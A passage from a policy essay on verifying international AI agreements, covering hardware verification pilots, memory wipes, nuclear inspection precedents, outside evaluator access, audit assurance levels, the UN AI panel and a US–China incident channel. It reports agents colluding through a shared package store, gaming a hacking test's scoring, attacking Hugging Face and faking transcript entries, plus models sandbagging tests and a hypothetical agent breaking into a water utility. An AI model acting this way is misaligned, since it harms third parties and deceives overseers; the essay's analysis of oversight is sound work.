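Two small companies are trying to build equipment based on these ideas, and most of what is known about their work comes from the companies themselves. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no results for the system as a whole.

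Amodo has published results for one component, the memory wipe. Taps and reruns can confirm the work that State B declares, but State B might keep a second model in memory and use it between declared jobs. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, explains that State A could make State B fill all the memory with specified data and then demand random pieces of it too quickly for State B to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. If State B answers correctly, the memory has no room for anything else.

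Amodo estimates from tests on its own hardware that wiping one unit of a current Nvidia system, the GB200, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the unit's disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because writing to disks slows sharply after the first few gigabytes. The company corrected its first figures, which had left out part of the security requirement. The tests measured speed when nobody was trying to cheat.

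Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test verification equipment against people trying to cheat it. The company is fitting the equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips between them, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute's specialists will try to defeat it with forged attestations, false power readings and hidden network routes. Lucid does not review their plan in advance and has promised to publish the results even if they are bad.

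Lucid's account gives targets and an 18-month timeline, but no results yet. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. That might be enough to notice a large secret training run, but an operator could hide a small one within the margin. The company says that the system is not good enough for a treaty, that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't detect undeclared computers. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that work on securing the computers used for reruns was behind schedule and that nobody had begun adversarial testing of recomputation. The published evidence therefore shows that several parts work in a laboratory, but not that a complete system would survive an attack by a state.

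### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. A state may have to show that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation that identifies it also reveals its design. Engineers built information barriers, which let a detector take the sensitive measurement but show the inspector only the conclusion. One of these systems, CIVET, analysed the radiation with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and displayed only a go or no-go result. A similar system called TRIS used purpose-built electronics for a single comparison.

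The protected computers in the AI proposals copy this idea of a detailed measurement and a tiny output, but the simplicity is much harder to copy. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely basic circuits. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts that an inspector could find. A computer that can rerun a frontier model is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so Cankaya wants each state to use its own machines and compare the answers.

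The second precedent concerns how rivals came to accept a verification method. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect for 16 years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The United States favoured burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviet Union preferred seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

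Amodo cites the experiment as an inspiration, and an AI version would be fairly easy to design. Each country could install taps on a small cluster running a model whose weights are already public, so neither would risk revealing secrets. Each could then secretly break the rules on its own cluster and see whether the other noticed. This would test the equipment against real opponents and give both governments experience with false alarms before anything important was at stake.

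But the scientists of 1988 were measuring the quantity that the treaty limited. They disagreed about instruments but agreed on what a kiloton was and that 200 kilotons exceeded the limit of 150. An underground explosion was also over in an instant, whereas a company can change its model at any time. Dong concludes that AI verification has to be continuous and jointly designed, and that a single certificate is not enough.

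### What a perfect proof would leave open

Suppose all of this works, and State A knows that State B's model scored 28% on a secret virology test with a pass mark of 30%, that the computers ran the test correctly, and that State B has used the same weights ever since. State A still doesn't know whether the model would have scored 60% with better tools, or whether it recognised the test and deliberately scored lower. Hashing the tools and instructions along with the weights would let State A check that State B had not improved them after the test, but not whether 30% was the right pass mark or whether the questions were relevant to making a pathogen.

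Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if a state can prove that its model scores below a certain level on a test, someone still has to work out separately whether requiring such a score addresses the danger.

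## Giving outside experts access to models

Independent experts could choose the tests and judge what the scores mean if companies gave them enough access to their models. How much access they need depends on the question they are trying to answer.

### What each kind of access can answer

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading AI models could usually do little more than enter prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that rigorous audits also needed the model's weights and activations, along with the developer's documents, data and code. Evaluators can now also ask to read a model's chain of thought.

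| What the evaluator gets | What it can show about a model's knowledge of viruses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the product gives dangerous answers to the questions asked | Whether a refusal comes from ignorance, training or a separate filter |
| Outputs and reasoning text | Whether the model considered an answer it didn't give, or mentioned being tested | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
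| Weights and activations | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden knowledge | What the developer's own tests found, and which other models it has |
| Documents and staff | Which data the developer removed, and who approved the release | Whatever staff conceal or don't know |

Suppose a company claims that its model never learned virology. An evaluator with the weights could train the model on a few virology answers. If it soon answered questions far beyond those examples, it probably had the knowledge already. An evaluator who can see only the model's outputs can't run this test. Casper and colleagues add that if a company knows which prompts an auditor will use, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

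*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats testing outputs as the minimum for any informative audit, because such testing gives direct evidence about the system, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a dangerous model may require more than the minimum.

Outside evaluators have gained deeper access since then. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI reviewers of that text found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google,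 Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used internally. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

Evaluators now also want access earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to carry out such embedded evaluations itself, but an unreleased model did drive the attack, which supports the argument.

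### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some leading models before release, with the developers' cooperation. The British institute has had unusually good access, including to the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

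Institutes have also tested foreign models with public weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Even if those tests were sound, a US government report on Chinese products was unlikely to convince the Chinese government.

Several governments have also tested models together. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

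In a joint exercise in February 2025, the institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Scoring also varied, because human reviewers and an AI judge sometimes disagreed about the same answer. Some prompts had to be adapted to the local culture to remain a fair test.

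In a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, which was sensible because scores depend so much on the tester's methods. But the exercises involved governments that were already willing to cooperate, and the multilingual exercise used models that anyone could download. They show how states might agree on a method, but not how a state could examine a rival's secret model.

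### What the Hugging Face records revealed

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. They received messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

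OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which they had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

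Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained each flag, so they didn't simply submit them. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face could tell from its own logs what the intruders did, but not why. A government with only those logs might reasonably have suspected espionage, so access to reasoning text could matter a great deal in a crisis between states.

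The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, and it provided a broader set after the investigators noted gaps. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This method is good at detecting accidental gaps but weaker against deliberate concealment, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts and could have removed matching entries from each.

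OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the questions covered. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. The investigators couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report, and it removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. METR could still tell readers whether it thought anything important was missing.

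The investigators could not read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 56 hours to read one million. They therefore delegated much of the reading to agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by the other 5% or so of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, they failed to make clear that an attacker's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments.

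OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside investigation informed the company's own analysis. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) makes clear that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit. The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did during one week, but little about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes.

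### Promises of closer scrutiny

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and question the people who work on it. On 29 September the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

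| Commitment | Legal force | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | A METR team began to receive employee-like access in October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | OpenAI counts its November agreements towards this pledge |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Required by law | The requirement begins in 2028 |

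Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's assessors include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access and appears to retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so later phases may go further.

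Some earlier work suggests what embedded evaluators could achieve. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, an employee from METR and another from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around specific safety claims that an evaluator can confirm or disprove. For example, a company might claim that its monitors would catch an agent trying to steal the model's weights, and an evaluator could test this by staging a theft.

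The companies and evaluators have argued about who controls publication of the results. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

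### How much confidence an audit can justify

An "audit" could mean three weeks of testing a chatbot or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit's result.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
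| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months, mainly testing outputs | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Hidden systems, or policies that staff ignore |
| AAL-2 | Months, with some internal data, documents and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas not sampled |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment or collusion |
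| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be by mid-year. It described the two highest levels as infeasible at the time, but said they might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began quickly. Several of its writers work for organisations that evaluate AI companies. Their expertise helps explain the proposal's detail, but their employers would gain work if it succeeded.

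METR's investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any level. The investigators read more internal reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor would, but they had only six days and could answer only agreed questions. Permanent access could bring an evaluator closer to AAL-3, but the evaluator would also have to be allowed to examine any part of the company and be paid by someone else.

### Why a foreign state may not accept the result

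Suppose a respected evaluator from State B spends six months inside the country's leading AI company and finds no sign that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. State B's government may be able to read the full report and punish the evaluator for fraud. State A sees only the published version, and may suspect that the evaluator softened the findings out of patriotism or to avoid losing access to the next model.

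State A could ask to send its own experts, but State B would worry that they might learn how to train a similar model or where its safeguards are weakest. Laws may also limit access. The American order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreigners can see. Brundage and colleagues also think that checking US–China cooperation on basic safety standards may ultimately require AAL-4, possibly with auditors from several countries.

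A mixed team of experts from both states could work inside the company. State A's experts could choose some of the tests and see the results firsthand, which no report can replace. To limit leaks, the team could work on computers that never leave the building and report only agreed conclusions. But the experts would still remember what they saw, so State B might let them test one model while refusing access to training methods and unreleased successors. That would leave State A with the kind of partial evidence it already distrusts. The two sides would also need a rule for what to publish when their experts disagree.

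Neutral evaluators might worry State B less, but there are few of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". An institute in a smaller state could hire foreign experts, but both governments would want to know where those experts had worked and who might employ them next, and would probably want a veto over the team.

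Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give government institutes a larger role. An international network of these institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would have more authority than a private evaluator. But it would have to rely on tests that cannot certify safety when deciding whether to stop a company's work, and a rival would quickly suspect political motives.

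States could instead agree on a set of tests and run them within their own borders. No foreigner would enter the company, and even governments hostile to each other could start with little preparation. State A would have to trust that State B had run the tests honestly on the right model, and the hashes and protected computers described earlier could help with this. Unless those computers hid the questions, State B would also see them and could train its model to answer them.

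Shared tests are the most realistic first step between the United States and China. Their institutes could test the same open-weight model separately, then compare scores and find out why they differed. Neither government would learn anything about the other's closed models, but the two could settle disputes over method before secrets were involved. For a closed model, a mixed team offers better evidence if both states will accept one. If they won't, neutral evaluators could be useful, provided both governments have agreed on them before a dispute begins.

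### Objections to outside access

Every person with access to a model is another possible source of a leak. METR itself had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. One partial safeguard, described by Casper and colleagues, is to let evaluators run any analysis on a model through an interface without being able to copy the weights. A company can also issue monitored computers or let different auditors see different parts of its work.

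Some protections would weaken the evaluation. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from observing the tests, because it could otherwise prepare for them next time. A ban on working for two companies would also reduce the already small supply of experts and make companies harder to compare. The ban may still be justified to protect the most valuable secrets, and limiting where evaluators can work seems less damaging than supervising their tests.

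Outside experts' independence is harder to protect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for this work, though METR accepts access and free use of models.

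Evaluators that refuse payment still need companies to invite them back. METR stood by the conclusions of its Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from requesting future investigations had affected its judgement calls while drafting and editing it. Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Legal rights of access, protection for whistleblowers and a public body that supervises auditors would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. Voluntary agreements protect evaluators much less, because the company can end them.

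Audits cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. But the upper estimates may be too low. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days at OpenAI. At that rate, computing alone would cost about $24 million a year, although few weeks would produce as much material to review as that attack did. Smaller developers and poorer states would find even the lower levels expensive, which is a good argument for sharing tests and evaluators.

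A favourable report could also make people less careful. An audit may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, or the company may connect the product to a new tool the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its level of assurance and the assumptions behind it, and expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

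## Shared scientific assessments and warnings between states

Auditors have to gain access to one company at a time, and most states are unlikely to get any into a foreign AI company. But governments can pool public evidence so that rival states at least argue from the same facts. They can also agree to warn one another when something goes wrong.

### Who writes the assessments, and under what rules

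The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific survey of advanced AI. It reviews published research and does not test models. Governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. The report describes disagreements among experts and does not recommend policies.

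The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 with a similar task. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. China and the United States together hold a tenth of the seats but have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

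The Panel works by broad consensus, so members agree with the findings in general but need not endorse every point. This helped 40 people publish a long report less than four months after they first met, but it also limits how governments can use the report. If American negotiators quote a sentence about models that deceive their testers, their Chinese counterparts can reply that the two Chinese scientists who supported the report may not have endorsed that sentence, and that neither spoke for Beijing. They can't easily dismiss the whole report, though, because those two scientists supported it.

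In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments have a much larger role. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it reports | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with short briefs | Every six to seven years |
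| What governments do | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Receive the finished report | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Who decides the wording | The writers | The members, by broad consensus | Experts, but governments approve the summary |

Governments find it hard to disown an IPCC summary that they have approved. But approval is slow and has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI panel that took seven years per assessment would be of little use, because an AI capability that doubled every seven months would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. The UN Panel is faster because it does not need governments' approval. This seems a sensible trade-off, though it leaves every government free to ignore the result.

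### What the Panel found about testing

In its July 2026 report, the Panel concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It contrasted AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess against common standards. Without similar assessments of AI, the Panel wrote, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

The Panel also wants testers to evaluate the whole system, including the model's tools, surroundings and users. A model that can do little harm in a chat window may be dangerous once it has a password and an internet connection. Tests of single agents can't detect the risks that arise when many agents interact. Ten days after the Panel published this warning, OpenAI's agents began their joint attack on Hugging Face.

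The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include measurement of their real-world effects. It also found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for several of these points, including its remark about goodwill, so governments should not treat the Panel's agreement with that report as independent confirmation.

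### What a panel without inspectors cannot settle

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right to examine a model, read a company's records or question its staff. For example, it reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and all four references it cites for this are the developers' own documents.

The IPCC also relies on other people's research, but scientists in any coastal country can measure sea temperature, whereas testing an unreleased AI model requires its developer's consent.

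Suppose State A asks the Panel whether State B's new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Panel could explain what published studies found about earlier models and how reliable their methods were, but it could not assess the new model until the company, or someone else with access, published evidence about it. The Panel's explanation would still be of some use to State A. If experts from both states already accept that a low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, their governments can skip that argument and discuss what access State A needs.

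### Pressure from governments and companies

Governments negotiating the Panel's design disagreed about how independent of them it should be. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose channel through which governments could guide the Panel, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The resulting resolution was vague and did not say how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. This could give a government that dislikes a finding an excuse to attack the process behind it.

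There was much wider agreement that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. It is reasonable to be suspicious of their presence, but without them the Panel might know less about frontier models. Excluding them would not remove the industry's influence, because companies also fund much of the research that the Panel reviews.

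The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report on 1 July to give governments a common scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Delegates had five days to read the report. The Panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

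Like the Panel, the dialogue covers only non-military matters, so governments that worry about an AI system starting a military crisis have to discuss that risk elsewhere. The United States and China have begun to do so directly.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the subject was more urgent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, 2026, *Bessent*).

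Bessent discussed the idea with China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line. Bessent hoped the dialogue would produce a shared view of the main risks, including non-state actors and agents that escape control.

The two presidents endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. According to the White House, they also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

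| Date in 2026 | Event | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Discussion of guardrails, nothing signed |
| 20 September | Bessent meets He Lifeng | Agreement on a dialogue and an emergency line |
| 25 September | The White House announces the results of the Washington summit | A dialogue, an incident channel, and a further meeting by November |
| 10 November | Bessent speaks in New York | A plan to exchange methods of testing models |
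| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken promises, no published rules |
| 27 November | Date set for the next round of the dialogue | – |

The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a useful addition to the incident channel, because if each side knew how the other tested its models, it could better judge a claim that nobody had foreseen an incident.

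The Shenzhen meeting settled very little on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that Trump did not explain what the promised "joint guardrails" would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the presidents' understanding about human involvement in military decisions. China's official summary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

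The two sides also had not yet defined the details of the incident channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which Brazil's Veja published on the day of the meeting.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. The article was published before that date, so it is not evidence that the round took place. It counts the September talks as the first round, which leaves out the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

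United Daily News adds that officials were preparing the dialogue through the two countries' trade talks. This gives the dialogue access to senior leaders and frequent contact, but also exposes it to trade disputes. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. If either side suspended trade talks in protest, the incident channel might stop working when the two governments most needed it.

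### An agent crosses a border

Suppose a company in State B is testing an unreleased AI agent and asks it to research how cities cope with drought. On a Sunday night, the agent finds a flaw in the remote-access system of a water company in State A. It gets in, copies maintenance records and restarts a pump controller. The restart leaves 40,000 homes with low water pressure until morning.

The water company sees connections from rented servers, perhaps in a third country, followed by a rapid series of commands. The speed suggests automation, but intelligence services automate their attacks too. The logs do not show who was running the agent, what task it had or why it restarted the controller.

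State B's company has most of that information in its records, but it may not have looked at them. OpenAI, for example, took up to 54 days to record its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal. State B's government knows only what the company has told it, which may be nothing. When State A's government demands an explanation on Monday, officials in State B could honestly deny knowing about the attack and still be wrong about where it came from.

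If the company finds the intrusion and reports it, State B can send a warning. The warning would need quite a lot of detail to be useful.

| What State A needs to know | What it can do with the information | Can State A check it? |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent entered, and from which addresses | Find the agent's activity in its own logs | Yes |
| Whether any copies of the agent are still running | Decide whether to disconnect the system | Partly, by watching for new activity |
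| Which flaw and which passwords the agent used | Close the flaw and change the passwords | Yes |
| What the agent copied or altered | Repair the damage and look for similar changes elsewhere | Mostly |
| What instructions the agent had | Judge whether anyone intended the attack | No |
| Whom to call, and when to expect more news | Ask questions before deciding how to respond | Yes |

The details that State A can check would make State B's account more believable. If State B lists four addresses and State A finds exactly those four in its logs, State B is probably describing what happened honestly, though it could still be lying about why it happened.

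Information about the flaw is also dangerous, because if the warning passes through State B's government, that government learns a way into State A's water supply, and possibly into other systems that use the same software. The governments could instead exchange only the basic notice, while the company sends the technical details directly to the victim in encrypted form. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US–China channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

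### Why neither side can easily show that it was an accident

State B could hand over the agent's instructions and the full record of its actions, but State B also has the strongest reason to falsify them. Even a genuine record might mislead State A, because an intelligence officer could have chosen a harmless-looking task that was likely to lead the agent to the water company. State A cannot prove hostile intent either, since its own logs would look much the same whether or not State B intended harm.

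Some methods for verifying agreements could help. If the company had regularly given an outside body hashes of its agents' records, it could show that nobody had edited the record of this incident afterward. Experts from both states could also give the same model the same task 20 times on an isolated copy of the water company's network. If it broke in six times without being told to, an accident would be much easier to believe. But State B would have to let foreign experts use an unreleased model, and State A would have to reveal how its water system works. Neither method could rule out a spoken order that left no record.

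State A will therefore probably have to judge how likely an accident is. Suppose it thinks that one in five such intrusions is deliberate, and that State B would send a false warning as cover for 30% of the deliberate ones. If r is the share of genuine accidents that State B reports, the probability that an intrusion was deliberate, given that a warning has arrived, is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × r)

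| Share of accidents that State B reports (r) | Chance of a deliberate attack if a warning arrives | Chance of a deliberate attack if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 64% |
| 10% | 43% | 16% |

A warning from State B reassures State A if State B reports most accidents, and in that case silence is alarming. If State B reports few accidents, a warning makes State A more suspicious than it was at the start, because a government that seldom hears about its companies' accidents may know about this one because it ordered the attack.

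The percentages are invented, but they show why a hotline has limited value if companies do not report incidents to their own governments. A hotline could also do harm. If State A believed that State B reported 90% of accidents when it reported only 10%, State A would hear nothing after most accidents and would conclude each time that an attack was more likely than not.

### What the channel still needs

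The United States and China do not seem to have agreed on what counts as an incident. The American proposal covered threats to national security, which could include almost anything. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. These call for different warnings. After an accident, the company's records can show most of what happened. If criminals in State B attack State A with a downloaded model, State B's government may know no more than State A's, and a warning would be more like a request for police assistance.

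The two governments also need a threshold for reporting. If one agent run in ten million entered a foreign computer without permission, every billion runs would produce 100 warnings, most of them about trivial events, and OpenAI alone had billions of runs to review. Officials might stop reading so many warnings carefully. Liu Chong's idea of several response levels would help, because minor cases could go into a monthly list and only serious ones would need a call.

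Nuclear safety provides a precedent for a threshold based on effects abroad. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to warn others if radioactive material from an accident may cross a border and affect their safety. An AI version could require a warning whenever an agent changes or disables a system in another country. But an AI agent's intrusion may go unnoticed and its apparent source may be false, whereas radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power station before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and gave evidence of its source.

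The reports required by California's and New York's laws go to state offices, so someone would still have to pass them to Washington and then to Beijing. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, not its agents, bears responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Blaming a company after an accident may encourage it to be careful, but may also discourage it from reporting accidents unless the law punishes failure to report more severely than the accident itself.

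Finally, each end of the line needs people who can understand a warning and act on it. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutes or from new regulators. Without such staff, a warning may be slow to reach anyone with authority, as happened with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

Some experts doubt the two governments will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

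The two sides could combine that conversation with a drill. Each could invent an incident like the one at the water company, send the other a warning about it, and time how long the other took to reach someone with the authority to decide. The drill would reveal no secrets about either country's models, and it would probably expose missing contacts and ambiguous terms faster than more speeches would.

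### The call for a UN body

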